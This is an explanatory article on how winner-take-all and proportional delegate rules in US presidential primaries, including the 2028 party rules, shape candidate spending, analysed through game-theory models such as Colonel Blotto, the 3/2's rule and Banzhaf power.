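# Winner-take-all and proportional delegate rules in US presidential primaries: how they shape where candidates spend

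## How delegates are awarded and what candidates must decide

The Democratic and Republican parties choose their candidates for US president by a vote of delegates at national conventions in the summer of the election year. In the first half of that year, the states hold primaries (elections by ballot) or caucuses (local party meetings where supporters register a preference), and the results determine how many of each state's delegates go to each candidate. A candidate needs a majority of delegates to win the nomination. For Republicans in 2024, that meant 1,215 out of 2,429, according to Ballotpedia's *Republican delegate rules, 2024*.

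Most delegates arrive at the convention committed to a candidate. Under the Republican National Committee's *Rules Of The Republican Party*, a state's result binds its delegates for at least one round of voting, with a few exceptions. Democrats ask their pledged delegates to reflect "in all good conscience" the sentiments of the voters who elected them. They also seat "automatic" delegates, such as governors and members of Congress, who attend because of their office and are not bound by any primary result.

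Some states give every delegate to the candidate who finishes first, others divide delegates by vote share, and many use rules in between. Candidates have limited money and few days to campaign, so a state's rule could plausibly change how much money and time they spend there. The rules also affect how closely the final delegate count matches the vote count.

### From votes to delegates

Under a statewide winner-take-all rule, the candidate with the most votes in the state gets all its delegates, even with well under half the vote. Under district-level winner-take-all, the leader in each congressional district, the area that elects one member of the House of Representatives, takes that district's delegates, and the statewide leader takes the remaining "at-large" delegates. California Republicans used this system, with three delegates at stake in each of 53 districts, until their primary moved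 to an earlier date for 2020, according to Frontloading HQ, a blog on nomination rules by the political scientist Josh Putnam.

A proportional rule divides delegates by vote share, usually among candidates who reach a threshold, the minimum share needed to receive any delegates. Hybrid rules combine proportional and winner-take-all allocation. The most common kind divides delegates proportionally unless one candidate wins half the vote, in which case that candidate receives all the delegates.

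Purely proportional and purely winner-take-all rules are less common than the terms suggest. In the Center for Politics' *A Glossary of National Convention Delegate Allocation*, Putnam counted five states that divided Republican delegates proportionally with no threshold in 2016, and ten states and territories that were truly winner-take-all. He described the rest as "winner-take-most or winner-take-more".

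Suppose a state has 50 delegates, and candidates A, B, C and D win 40%, 35%, 15% and 10% of the vote. For the rules that use districts, assume the state has 12 districts with three delegates each, plus 14 at-large delegates.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide winner-take-all | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| District-level winner-take-all (A leads in 7 districts, B in 4, C in 1) | 35 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
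| Proportional, no threshold, before rounding | 20 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Proportional, 15% threshold | 22 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Proportional, 20% threshold | 27 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid: 20% threshold, winner-take-all at 50% | 27 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid: first place in each district gets 2, second gets 1; at-large proportional with 20% threshold | 31 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows the rule that Georgia Republicans used in 2016, assuming that every district votes like the state as a whole.

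The row with a 15% threshold uses the arithmetic in the Democratic National Committee's *Report of the DNC Rules and Bylaws Committee* (2026). D falls below the threshold, while C, with exactly 15%, qualifies. The state party then recalculates the shares of the three remaining candidates, who together hold 90% of the vote, as 44.444% for A, 38.889% for B and 16.667% for C. Multiplying by 50 gives 22.22, 19.44 and 8.33 delegates. The whole numbers add up to 49, and the remaining delegate goes to B, who has the largest fraction.

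Delegate counts in real Democratic contests follow vote shares less closely than this, because the party repeats the calculation separately in each district. Suppose a district with three delegates votes 40-35-15-10. The multiplication gives 1.33, 1.17 and 0.50, so A and B get one delegate each and the leftover goes to C, who gets as many delegates with 15% of the vote as A does with 40%. It also matters whether a district has an even or odd number of delegates. In a two-candidate race, a four-delegate district splits two and two until the leader passes 62.5%, whereas in a three-delegate district a candidate needs to pass only 50% to win a second delegate. In a close race, a campaign can therefore gain a delegate by moving a few votes in a three-delegate district, but would probably gain nothing by doing the same in a four-delegate one.

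For a candidate deciding where to spend, the totals in the table matter less than how many delegates move when the vote shifts. If B takes three points from A, B leads by 38% to 37%. Under statewide winner-take-all, all 50 delegates move from A to B. With proportional division and a 15% threshold, only one does, changing the count from 22-20-8 to 21-21-8. Small shifts can also move many delegates under proportional and hybrid rules when a candidate is near a threshold. C receives eight delegates at 15% and none at 14.9%. Under the hybrid rule with a 50% trigger, A would get 33 delegates by beating B 49% to 26%, and all 50 by beating B 51% to 24%.

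Thresholds have the most effect when many candidates are running. Iowa Republicans had no threshold in 2016, and Ted Cruz, who finished first, received nearly 28% of the delegates. Putnam calculated for the Center for Politics that a 20% threshold would have raised Cruz's share to 36%, because nearly a quarter of the vote went to candidates who fell below that mark. Once only two strong candidates remain, a threshold has little effect, but one of them is much more likely to reach a 50% trigger.

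### How the parties came to differ

Both parties once allowed winner-take-all primaries. In 1972 George McGovern won about 44% of the vote in California's Democratic primary, some five points more than Hubert Humphrey, and took all 271 of the state's delegates. Humphrey's supporters challenged this at the convention and lost, but the party banned statewide winner-take-all primaries from 1976. A loophole remained in states where voters elected delegates by name in each district, because one candidate's supporters could win all of a district's delegate seats. Democrats closed it for good from 1992, and every state has since had to divide its pledged delegates proportionally, with a 15% threshold.

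Republicans set no such national rule and left the method to state parties and legislatures. In 2012, however, the national committee required proportional division in contests held in March or earlier. For 2016 the party shortened that period to end before March 15 but also tightened the definition of "proportional", as the Center for Politics reported at the time. States voting later have remained free to choose their own method, and surprisingly few have chosen pure winner-take-all. Their reasons, discussed later, involve the state's own influence as well as favoured candidates.

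The Republican restriction also allows a rule that counts as proportional under the party's definition to give every delegate to one candidate. When California's primary moved into the restricted period, the state party replaced its district-level winner-take-all rule with a 20% threshold and a 50% trigger. Frontloading HQ judged that the state party had designed the new rules to deliver the whole delegation to President Trump, who was then seeking renomination.

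### The rules for 2028

The Democratic National Committee adopted its 2028 rules in Austin on August 15, 2026, with one amendment, on ranked-choice voting (Frontloading HQ, 2026). The rules keep the 15% threshold for winning delegates, both in districts and statewide. If nobody reaches 15%, the threshold becomes half of the front-runner's share. Each state chooses 75% of its base delegation in congressional districts or smaller areas and 25% at large. It then adds pledged party leaders and elected officials equal to 15% of the base, and divides their places according to the statewide vote.

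Most states must vote between March 7 and June 13. Six have permission to go earlier:

- South Carolina, January 22
- Nevada, February 1
- New Hampshire, February 8
- New Mexico, February 15
- Michigan, February 22
- Virginia, February 29

Under Democratic rules, a state that votes on an unapproved date now loses all its delegates, up from half, and its party owes a $270,000 fine, according to Frontloading HQ (2026). A state also loses all its delegates if it abandons proportional division or uses a threshold other than 15%. The rules make an exception for a state party that can prove it tried in good faith to stop its legislature from causing the violation.

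Candidates also face a penalty that limits where they can spend. Anyone who campaigns in a state with an unapproved date before it votes forfeits the pledged delegates from every state that has permission to vote early. The Democratic National Committee's definition of campaigning includes advertising, hiring staff, opening an office and appearing in public. The penalty is most likely to matter in New Hampshire, where state law requires the primary to come at least seven days before any similar contest, as ABC News' *Democrats gathering to give final approval to 2028 presidential primary calendar* (2026) noted. That law conflicts with a South Carolina primary on January 22. If New Hampshire follows it, a Democrat who spends money there risks losing delegates from the other early states.

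In September 2026 Republicans confirmed that they would keep their traditional four early states, in the order Iowa, New Hampshire, Nevada and South Carolina, according to Frontloading HQ's *Iowa Republican caucuses remain at the head of the 2028 presidential primary* (2026). The party's rules set no exact dates for these contests but bar them before January 1. Every other state must wait until March 1. If a state with 30 or more delegates holds its contest earlier, it keeps only nine, plus its three members of the national committee; a smaller state keeps six plus those three.

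That penalty could conflict with the Democratic calendar. Many states hold both parties' primaries on one day, and the February dates for New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia are too early for Republicans. State parties can sometimes get around this. In 2024, Nevada Republicans ignored the state-run primary and awarded their delegates through caucuses two days later, as Frontloading HQ's *Nevada a part of both parties' early state lineups for 2028* (2026) recounts.

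Republican rules still ban winner-take-all contests before March 15. Rule 16(c)(3) requires proportional allocation in that period, but Rule 16(c)(4) lets a state set a threshold of up to 20% to qualify for delegates, and a winner-take-all trigger of 50% or higher, above which a candidate receives all of them. If only one candidate clears the qualifying threshold, the default is now to divide the delegates by vote share. Previously, that candidate could win the whole delegation by accident.

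It is unclear whether a state that uses winner-take-all too early would still lose half its delegation. That penalty applied in the 2020 cycle, when Colorado Republicans adopted a winner-take-all rule for an early March primary and then rewrote it before the deadline. Rule 17(a) still contains a 50% cut in the version of the rules that the Republican National Committee had posted by October 2025, but the cut applies to violations of Rule 16(c)(2), which now sets the last permissible date in June and does not address winner-take-all.

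This looks like a numbering error. For the same violation, Rule 17(b) orders the convention to divide the state's at-large delegates proportionally among candidates with more than 10% of the vote, which makes sense if the state held a winner-take-all primary too early but not if it voted too late. The committee amended its rules in January 2026, as the Republican National Committee's *Call of the 2026 Republican Ceremonial National Convention* (2026) records, and again that September, so it may have corrected the reference. The party's deadline for changes affecting 2028 passed on September 30, 2026. The ban is therefore firm, and the party evidently intended the 50% cut, though the final text may not provide for it.

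### The decision as a game

A campaign's choice of where to spend depends on what its rivals do, and game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. In the basic model, each of several candidates splits a fixed budget among the states, and each state is worth some number of delegates. The budget can be money or days of the candidate's time.

Both parties give more delegates to states that have supported them, so a state's delegate count doesn't depend only on its population. By Frontloading HQ's count, 17 of Missouri's 54 Republican delegates in 2024 were bonuses for voting Republican in various elections. Within states, Democrats give more delegates to districts with more Democratic voters, from as few as three to about ten, while Republicans give every district three. A Republican primary vote therefore counts for more in a heavily Democratic district, where fewer people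 vote in the Republican primary.

These models descend from the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide an army among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it outright, and the aim is to win the most battlefields. With six units each and three battlefields, 2-2-2 loses to 3-3-0, which loses to 4-0-2, which loses to 0-3-3. Any predictable plan can be beaten, so a good commander has to randomise.

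Elections are less abrupt than this. A campaign that outspends its rival by one dollar has not thereby won the state, and most models of primaries replace the all-or-nothing battle with a contest success function, a formula that turns rival candidates' spending in a state into each one's chance of winning it. The simplest is a candidate's own spending divided by total spending:

p = x / (x + y)

Here x is the candidate's spending in the state, y is the combined spending of all rivals, and p is the candidate's chance of winning the state. If A spends $3 million and B spends $1 million, A has a 75% chance of winning. Another million from A raises that only to 80%, while another million from B instead would raise B's chance from 25% to 40%. These diminishing returns stop candidates in the model from spending everything in one state. The formula is crude because it treats candidates as equally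 appealing and leaves out home-state advantages and news coverage.

Under either type of rule, a candidate's expected number of delegates from a state is d × p, where d is the number of delegates at stake. In a winner-take-all state, p is the candidate's chance of winning all d delegates. In a proportional state, p can be read as the candidate's share of the vote, and so roughly of the delegates. The risk differs between the two rules. If p is 60% and d is 50, the candidate receives about 30 delegates under proportional division, but either 50 or none under winner-take-all.

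The behaviour predicted by the models is an equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each candidate, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Suppose two candidates with $4 million each compete for a state with 30 delegates and a state with 10, and both want as many delegates as possible. If both spend $3 million in the large state and $1 million in the small one, each expects 20 delegates. A candidate who switches to an even split expects 30 × 2/5 in the large state and 10 × 2/3 in the small one, or about 18.7 in total. One who puts everything into the large state expects about 17.1. No other split yields more than 20, so the original plans form an equilibrium.

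When states vote in turn, candidates can revise their plans after each result, so the models need a stricter notion of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no candidate can gain by changing course at any stage, whatever has happened so far. This rules out plans that rest on empty threats, such as a threat to spend heavily in a later state even when doing so would no longer be worthwhile.

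Where candidates should spend depends on what they want. A delegate-maximising candidate wants the largest expected number of delegates, while a win-maximising candidate wants only the best chance of winning the nomination, regardless of the margin. If two candidates compete in three winner-take-all states with 45, 45 and 10 delegates, the small state is worth less than a quarter of a large one to a delegate-maximiser, but all three are worth the same to a win-maximiser because any two make a majority. Real candidates presumably lean towards winning, although a candidate with no hope of the nomination may still want delegates as bargaining power at the convention.

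Writers on primaries also use the word "proportional" for two different things. One is proportional spending, in which candidates spend on each state in proportion to its number of delegates, as in the equilibrium with 30 and 10. The other is proportional delegates, meaning that each candidate's share of delegates equals their share of votes. Either can occur without the other. If the two states in that example are winner-take-all, both candidates can divide their money three to one, and one of them can still take all 40 delegates with 51% of the vote in each state. If both states instead divide their delegates exactly by vote share, the candidates may still spend most of their money in the smaller state because it votes first.

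## Models in which all states vote at once

In the simplest model, a state is worth d × p delegates on average under either type of rule, so a candidate who wants to maximise delegates has the same best spending plan under both. Lawrence Friedman derived that plan in 1958 for two rivals dividing their advertising budgets among markets. Each rival spends on every market in proportion to the market's value. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) extended the result to any number of competitors, with equal or unequal budgets.

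However, spending that lifts a candidate from 50% to 51% in a close state adds one point to the vote share but may add far more than one point to the chance of finishing first. *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning* (Brams and Davis, 1974) builds a model around this difference. The model is of the November general election, in which nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes. This system, the Electoral College, works much like a set of winner-take-all primaries held on a single day.

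### The 3/2's rule

Two candidates have equal budgets, and each tries to maximize their expected number of electoral votes. Committed voters split evenly in every state, so the uncommitted voters decide the outcome. Each uncommitted voter independently chooses candidate A with probability p = x / (x + y), where x and y are A's and B's spending in that state. In the simpler model, p was instead the chance of winning the whole state.

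If A and B spend the same amount, each uncommitted voter is like a coin toss. In a state with n such voters, A's share of them averages 50%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 0.5/√n. Quadrupling the number of voters halves this spread, from 0.1 percentage points for 250,000 voters to 0.05 points for a million, because lucky and unlucky tosses cancel out more fully when there are more of them.

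Now A spends slightly more in both states, enough to raise each voter's p from 50% to 50.05%. In the larger state, this moves the average by one standard deviation and raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 84%. In the smaller state, it moves the average by half a standard deviation and raises the chance to 69%. As the rise in p gets smaller, the ratio between the two gains approaches two, the square root of four, and each gain approaches √(2n/π) times the rise in p.

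Each further dollar also buys less than the one before. When both candidates spend x in a state, an extra dollar from A raises p by 1/(4x). In a state with d electoral votes, that dollar therefore adds this much to A's expected total:

d × √(2n/π) × 1/(4x)

If the amount were larger in one state than in another, A could gain by moving money to the state where it is larger. The best plan therefore makes the amount equal in every state, which requires x to be proportional to d × √n. Since a state's electoral votes are roughly proportional to its number of voters, x is roughly proportional to d × √d, or d to the power 3/2.

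If three winner-take-all states have 100, 25 and 25 delegates, and electorates in the same ratio, raising the delegate counts to the power 3/2 gives 1,000, 125 and 125. Each candidate therefore spends 80% of the budget in the large state and 10% in each small one. The large state has four times the delegates of a small one but gets eight times the money, or twice as much per voter. For the actual Electoral College, Brams and Davis calculated that voters in the largest states were up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

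If the three states divide their delegates by votes, finishing first no longer matters. A expects d × p delegates from each state, an extra dollar adds d/(4x), and the number of voters no longer affects the calculation. Spending is then proportional to delegates, at 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%. A national popular vote would have the same effect, which Brams and Davis considered an advantage.

The proportional plan is also more secure. If one candidate follows it, a rival with the same budget can't do better by dividing the money differently. Brams and Davis acknowledged that the 3/2's plan is safe only against small departures. *Electing the President*, a teaching guide to a textbook chapter on the subject, describes how a rival can exploit the 3/2's plan by giving up on some states and using the money saved to outspend the candidate in others.

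In the three-state example, a candidate who abandons one small state can spend 11% more than the rival in both of the others. If the large state has a million uncommitted voters and each small state has 250,000, even a 1% advantage in spending makes victory almost certain, so the candidate who abandoned a state would expect about 125 delegates instead of 75. With this many independent voters, the outcome shifts nearly as abruptly as in Colonel Blotto, and candidates may again have to randomise. Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, found no equilibrium in fixed plans in their model of the Electoral College and computed one in which candidates choose among plans at random.

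### Candidates who care only about winning

Brams and Davis assume that candidates want as many electoral votes as possible. Lake's *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model* (1979) instead assumes that candidates maximise their chance of winning. If their budgets are equal, they do best to spend in proportion to each state's Banzhaf power, a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in 1965.

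A state's Banzhaf power is the share of possible outcomes in the other states that leave its delegates to decide the winner. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give an example with four winner-take-all states worth 12, 9, 6 and 2 delegates, where a majority is 15 of the 29. Candidate A's wins and losses in the states worth 9, 6 and 2 can combine in eight ways, which give A 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 11, 15 or 17 delegates. The 12-delegate state decides the race if A has at least 3 but fewer than 15 without it. Four of the eight totals (6, 8, 9 and 11) are in that range, so the state's Banzhaf power is 4/8, or one half.

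The same count gives one half for the states with 9 and 6 delegates and zero for the smallest, because any two of the three larger states make a majority without it. A candidate maximising the chance of winning would therefore spend a third of the budget in each of the larger states and nothing in the smallest.

The following table compares this plan with the other two, assuming each state's electorate is proportional to its delegates. The last example, with one state worth three delegates and four worth one each, comes from Duffy and Matros. The large state decides the race unless all four small states vote the same way, so it is decisive in 14 of the 16 possible combinations of their results. Each small state is decisive in only two of the 16 combinations of the other states' results.

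| Delegates in each state | Proportional spending | 3/2's rule | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 25, 25 | 66.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | 80%, 10%, 10% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 12, 9, 6, 2 | 41.4%, 31.0%, 20.7%, 6.9% | 48.3%, 31.4%, 17.1%, 3.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3%, 0% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 42.9%, then 14.3% each | 56.5%, then 10.9% each | 63.6%, then 9.1% each |

A candidate who cares only about winning can thus give the largest state either more or less than its proportional share. In the first row, one state has a majority by itself, so the others are worthless to such a candidate. In the second row, the largest state gets less than its share.

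Banzhaf power counts every outcome in the other states as equally likely, which is unrealistic when one candidate has more money. Duffy and Matros proved that spending in proportion to Banzhaf power remains an equilibrium with three states if the larger budget is at most three times the smaller, and with four states if the larger budget exceeds the smaller by less than about 22%. In their five-state example, when one candidate has twice the other's money, their formula puts 61.5% of each budget in the large state instead of 63.6%, provided that an equilibrium in fixed plans exists.

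Banzhaf power departs further from delegate counts in these small examples than in contests with many states and none dominant, where the two are nearly proportional. Gelman and colleagues found that, in the Electoral College, a straight line relating power to electoral votes came within 10% of every state's power. If spending raises a candidate's chance of winning a whole state, as in Duffy and Matros's version of Lake's model, candidates who maximise their chance of winning a 50-state contest would spend almost in proportion to each state's delegates.

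Lake nevertheless predicted disproportionate spending in large states, because Lake's version calculates power for individual voters. A voter's Banzhaf power is the state's power multiplied by the chance that the voter breaks a tie within the state. If each voter chooses as if by coin toss, that chance is proportional to 1/√n in a state with n voters. Adding it up over all n voters gives √n, the same factor as in the 3/2's rule. *Multi-Battle n-Player Dynamic Contests* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2018) quotes Lake's remark that "the Banzhaf and 3/2's rules give virtually the same results". The extra spending in large states therefore comes mainly from the assumption about voters, and hardly at all from the candidates' goal.

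The goal matters more when states lean towards one candidate. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compared two parties competing for legislative seats when they maximise expected seats and when they maximise the chance of a majority. The two goals can lead to qualitatively different behaviour, partly because of imbalances between the parties.

In a small example, candidates A and B compete in three winner-take-all states with equal numbers of delegates. In the first two, A's money counts for four times as much as B's, so with equal spending A has an 80% chance of winning each. The third is a toss-up. An extra dollar changes A's chance of winning a state, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 in the first two states and 0.25 in the third. Candidates who want to maximise their delegates therefore spend 44% of their money in the toss-up state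 and 28% in each of the others.

Candidates who maximise their chance of winning spend a third of their money in each state. B needs two states and so must win at least one where A is ahead. Each of those states is therefore decisive more often than the toss-up, 50% of the time against 32%, which exactly offsets the weaker effect of money in them. *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, by the economist David Strömberg, applies both considerations to the Electoral College. In its model, candidates spend most in states that are both likely to be decisive nationally and very close. Using opinion polls from September of the election year, Strömberg found that the model's recommended plans closely resembled what campaigns did.

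### Size or closeness

Brams and Davis tested their 3/2's rule on the appearances of presidential and vice-presidential candidates from 1960 to 1972 and found that it explained them well. George Wallace's third-party campaign of 1968 was an exception, because its appearances correlated slightly more with proportional spending (0.87) than with the 3/2's rule (0.84), though Wallace and his running mate skipped nearly a third of the states.

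Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, objected that much of this support was coincidental, because candidates visit states where the race is close and large states tended to be closer. A campaign that cared only about closeness would therefore appear to favour large states. Winner-take-all still matters in this account because it gives candidates little reason to visit a lopsided state.

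To measure the pattern, they fitted a curve in which effort in a state is proportional to its electoral votes raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means effort is proportional to electoral votes, and 1.5 matches the 3/2's rule. In 1960 the estimates were 1.37 for the Democrats and 1.56 for the Republicans. Once they accounted for how close the race was in each state, much of the tilt toward large states disappeared, but some remained in the two competitive elections, 1960 and 1968.

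They attributed the remainder to the way campaigns plan. Visits come in whole numbers, so a small state whose proportional share is less than one visit may get none, and this can happen again each time the campaign revises its schedule. When they split campaigns into the first five weeks and the last three and left out unvisited states, all but one of the exponents fell between 0.76 and 1.22. They considered the assumption behind this comparison tenuous because it ignores why candidates skip a state. Skipped states also make the exponents less reliable. The method uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so the researchers had to add a small number to each zero. For the Democrats in 1972, adding 0.5 instead of 0.1 changed the exponent from 1.72 to 1.24.

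Brams and Davis replied that their model already accounts for closeness. If voters decide independently of one another, percentage margins shrink as states grow, and their critics' figures showed this pattern. In their view, controlling for closeness therefore removes part of the effect that the rule predicts. Brams and Davis also defended the simplicity of their model against an alternative they considered overcomplicated.

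In their *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* (1975), Colantoni and colleagues accepted that margins are narrower in larger states but pointed out that the model also predicts how wide those margins should be.

Their argument is stronger. Even if every voter were uncommitted, the margin in a state with a million voters would typically be about 0.1 percentage points. Actual margins are usually many times wider, so coin tosses cannot explain them, even if large states tend to have closer results.

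Bartels (1985), in *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign*, used fuller data on Jimmy Carter's 1976 general-election campaign, covering money and staff as well as visits. The visit figures came from a Senate committee report, the advertising figures from Carter's advertising agency, and the rest from the campaign's records. Bartels estimated the same kind of exponent for four resources, first using only electoral votes, then controlling for closeness, urban density, southern location and Carter's experience in each state's primary.

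| Resource | Exponent | Exponent with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate trips | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Television and radio advertising | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| Money for state organisations | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| State campaign staff | 1.13 | 0.99 |

California had 15 times as many electoral votes as Wyoming. The campaign spent about 160 times as much on advertising in California as in Wyoming ($1,121,000 against $7,000), but employed only about 19 times as many staff there (56 against three).

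Bartels explained that a model of vote-winning fits advertising and trips best because headquarters in Atlanta controlled these directly and used them to win votes. The other money and staff went to local organisers and served partly to keep supporters happy and preserve traditions.

The figures are less helpful in choosing between models. Bartels put the exponent implied by voters' Banzhaf power at 1.72. This is probably higher than 1.5 because small states have more electoral votes than their populations warrant. The first column fits 1.72 very well. But with controls, the exponent for advertising is close to 1.5 and the one for trips is lower still. The choice between columns depends on the earlier dispute over whether closeness is a separate influence or part of the effect of size.

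### Whether voters choose independently

Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption that produces the square root, which is that voters are independent. If they are, the typical percentage margin should be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. Across state results in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. Elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and national elections in Europe, also gave values closer to 0 than to −0.5.

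The likely reason is that events such as a recession or a scandal shift opinion across a whole state, region or country, and a larger electorate does not cancel out these shifts. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If California behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would be about six times as predictable, but forecasts for large states are not appreciably more accurate than forecasts for small ones.

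A simulation supported this explanation. For each election, the researchers shifted the presidential vote in all 435 congressional districts so that the national result was a tie, then assigned the districts to states at random. This removed national, regional and state swings but kept the variety of real districts. The best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting implies. Grofman, Lindner and Owen likewise argue that the standard measures of voting power mislead because they ignore differences between states and correlations within them.

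If the spread of results is proportional to a state's size to the power −a, a small push changes the chance of winning in proportion to size to the power a, and the best campaign spending is proportional to size to the power 1 + a. If voters decide independently, a is 0.5, which gives the 3/2's rule. With a = 0.16, the exponent is 1.16, and the large state in the 100-25-25 example gets about 71% of the money instead of 80%. If size doesn't affect predictability, a is zero and the best spending is proportional to size, even under winner-take-all.

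Carter's 1976 campaign concentrated its advertising in large states about as much as the models predicted, but the models' explanation was largely wrong. Closeness probably accounts for some of the concentration, and Bartels's controls reduce it, though not to a proportional level.

### From the general election to primaries

The distinction between winning votes and winning states matters more in primaries because winner-take-all and proportional rules operate in the same contest. A Republican candidate may have to choose between a winner-take-all state and a proportional one of the same size. With coin-toss voters, the formulas above give the absurd result that a winner-take-all state with a million voters would get about 800 times as much money as a proportional state of the same size.

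A more realistic calculation allows for swings that move many voters together. If two candidates are level in the polls and the final vote share has a standard deviation of five points around the forecast, one extra point of the vote raises the chance of finishing first by about eight points. In a state with 50 delegates, that is worth four delegates on average under winner-take-all and half a delegate under proportional division, so candidates trying to maximise their delegates would spend about eight times as much in the winner-take-all state. A state that expects a close race therefore has a reason to award its delegates as a bloc.

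The advantage shrinks quickly as the race becomes lopsided. If the forecast is 60% to 40%, an extra point raises the leader's chance of winning by only about one point, and candidates spend roughly the same under either rule. With a wider gap, they spend more in the proportional state. A winner-take-all rule therefore draws money to a state mainly when its contest is close, whatever the state's size.

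The 3/2 exponent does not transfer well to primaries, because it depends on electoral votes being roughly proportional to voters. Republican bonus delegates make delegate counts less proportional to voters across states, and each district within a state gets three delegates regardless of how many voters it has. Under district-level winner-take-all, spending in the independent-voter model would be proportional to the square root of a district's electorate. Without the square-root step, candidates would spend the same amount in all equally close districts.

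Dividing delegates in proportion to votes still leaves some winner-take-all incentives. In a two-candidate Democratic race, the middle delegate in each three-delegate district goes to whoever gets more votes. Weaker candidates face a similar jump in delegates when they reach the minimum vote share needed to win any.

Primary voters also choose among candidates of one party, so they can change their minds more easily than general-election voters with fixed party loyalties. Shared swings are therefore probably larger and the square-root step even less reliable. Many primaries also have more than two serious candidates. Friedman's proportional result still holds in that case, as Duffy and Matros showed, but the 3/2's rule and Lake's result assume two candidates.

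Real primaries differ from these models most in timing. On Super Tuesday, in early March, many states vote together, and candidates face something like the simultaneous problem. During the rest of the season, they see some results before deciding what to spend next, and those who run out of money or lose hope of winning can drop out. Brams and Davis treated primaries as a separate problem in *Optimal Resource Allocation in Presidential Primaries* (1982). Anbarci and colleagues later showed that proportional spending can still hold when states vote in turn if candidates maximise delegates, but that it can fail with as few as four states if they maximise the chance of winning.

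## Models in which states vote in turn and budgets are fixed

Anbarci and colleagues built a model to find out whether spending stays proportional when candidates can react to results. Any number of candidates compete in a series of states, in an order everyone knows in advance. Each candidate starts with a fixed budget, and budgets may differ. In each state the candidates choose their spending simultaneously, and the winner takes all the delegates. Before the next state votes, everyone sees who won and how much each rival spent. Money left over at the end is worthless, and each state has less than half of the delegates.

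A candidate's chance of winning a state is again their own spending divided by total spending, p = x / (x + y). A fixed budget suits campaign days better than money, because the calendar fixes the number of days, whereas donors can add money at any time.

### Candidates who maximise delegates

Suppose first that every candidate is a delegate-maximiser. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail's main result is that there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each candidate spends this amount in each state:

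remaining budget × (this state's delegates ÷ all delegates still to be won)

If two candidates have $100 each and three states worth 20, 10 and 10 delegates vote in that order, each candidate spends 100 × 20/40 = $50 in the first state, 50 × 10/20 = $25 in the second and the last $25 in the third. Because the rule is based on the remaining budget, it still applies after a mistake. A candidate who spent $60 in the first state would spend $20 in each of the others.

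The proof checks whether a candidate could gain by breaking this rule in one state and following it afterwards. The candidate has an amount *a* of money left, and all rivals combined have *b*. The ratio *k* is the number of delegates still to be won divided by the number at stake in the current state, so *k* is 2 at the start of the example.

If everyone follows the rule, each candidate spends 1/k of their money, and the candidate's chance of winning the state is a / (a + b). Everyone's money shrinks by the same proportion, so this chance stays the same in every later state.

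Now the candidate spends an extra amount e, which is negative if they underspend. Their chance in the current state becomes

(a + ke) / (a + b + ke)

They have e less for the remaining states. If they then return to the rule, their chance in each of those states is

((k − 1)a − ke) / ((k − 1)(a + b) − ke)

The later states together hold k − 1 times as many delegates as the current one. Multiplying the later chance by k − 1, adding the current chance and comparing the total with what the rule would have given produces the candidate's expected loss, measured in multiples of the current state's delegates:

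b × k³ × e² / [(a + b) × (a + b + ke) × ((k − 1)(a + b) − ke)]

This can't be negative, because e is squared and the denominator is positive: a candidate cannot spend less than nothing or more than they have. Overspending and underspending therefore both lose delegates. In the example, a candidate who spends $60 instead of $50 in the first state expects 10.9 delegates there instead of 10, but only 8.9 instead of 10 from the other two states. The total falls from 20 to 19.8.

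In a contest with a fixed number of stages, a candidate who cannot gain by departing from a plan once cannot gain by departing from it several times either. In the last state, the candidates spend whatever they have left. The rule is therefore an equilibrium from any point in the race, whatever has happened before.

Earlier results don't affect the plan because a delegate is worth the same to these candidates whether they are ahead or behind. They spend the same amount in each state as they would if all the states voted on one day. Since p can also stand for a share of the vote, this conclusion also applies to a calendar that mixes winner-take-all and proportional states.

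Whether candidates would arrive at this equilibrium depends partly on whether there are others. Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail's 2022 draft left that question open. The published article, *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2023), shows that there are no others when two candidates face the simple formula for p. One candidate's gain is then the other's loss, and in such games any equilibrium plan must be a best reply to every equilibrium plan of the opponent. The only best reply to proportional spending is proportional spending, which rules out any other equilibrium. This argument does not work for three or more candidates, and the question remains open in that case.

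The 2022 draft also lets budgets change during the race, for example when a donor gives money after several states have voted. Candidates then apply the same rule to their new totals. This works if the money is a surprise, but it can fail if candidates expect it. Suppose two candidates have $100 each for two equal states, and both know that one of them will receive another $100 before the second state votes. If each spends $50 in the first state, an extra dollar there helps either candidate more than a dollar saved, because total spending will be higher in the second state. Both would therefore spend more than $50 in the first state.

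Resources that can be reused have a similar effect. In a two-candidate model by Sela and Erez, which Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail later extended, using one unit of a resource may reduce a candidate's budget by less than one unit. A television advertisement that a campaign can show again in the next state might be an example. In Sela and Erez's model, spending on equal states stays level or declines over time.

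### Why large states get no extra money

The 3/2's rule gave large winner-take-all states more than their proportional share of spending, but winner-take-all has no such effect in this model. The difference comes from what each model assumes spending can achieve, not from the order of voting.

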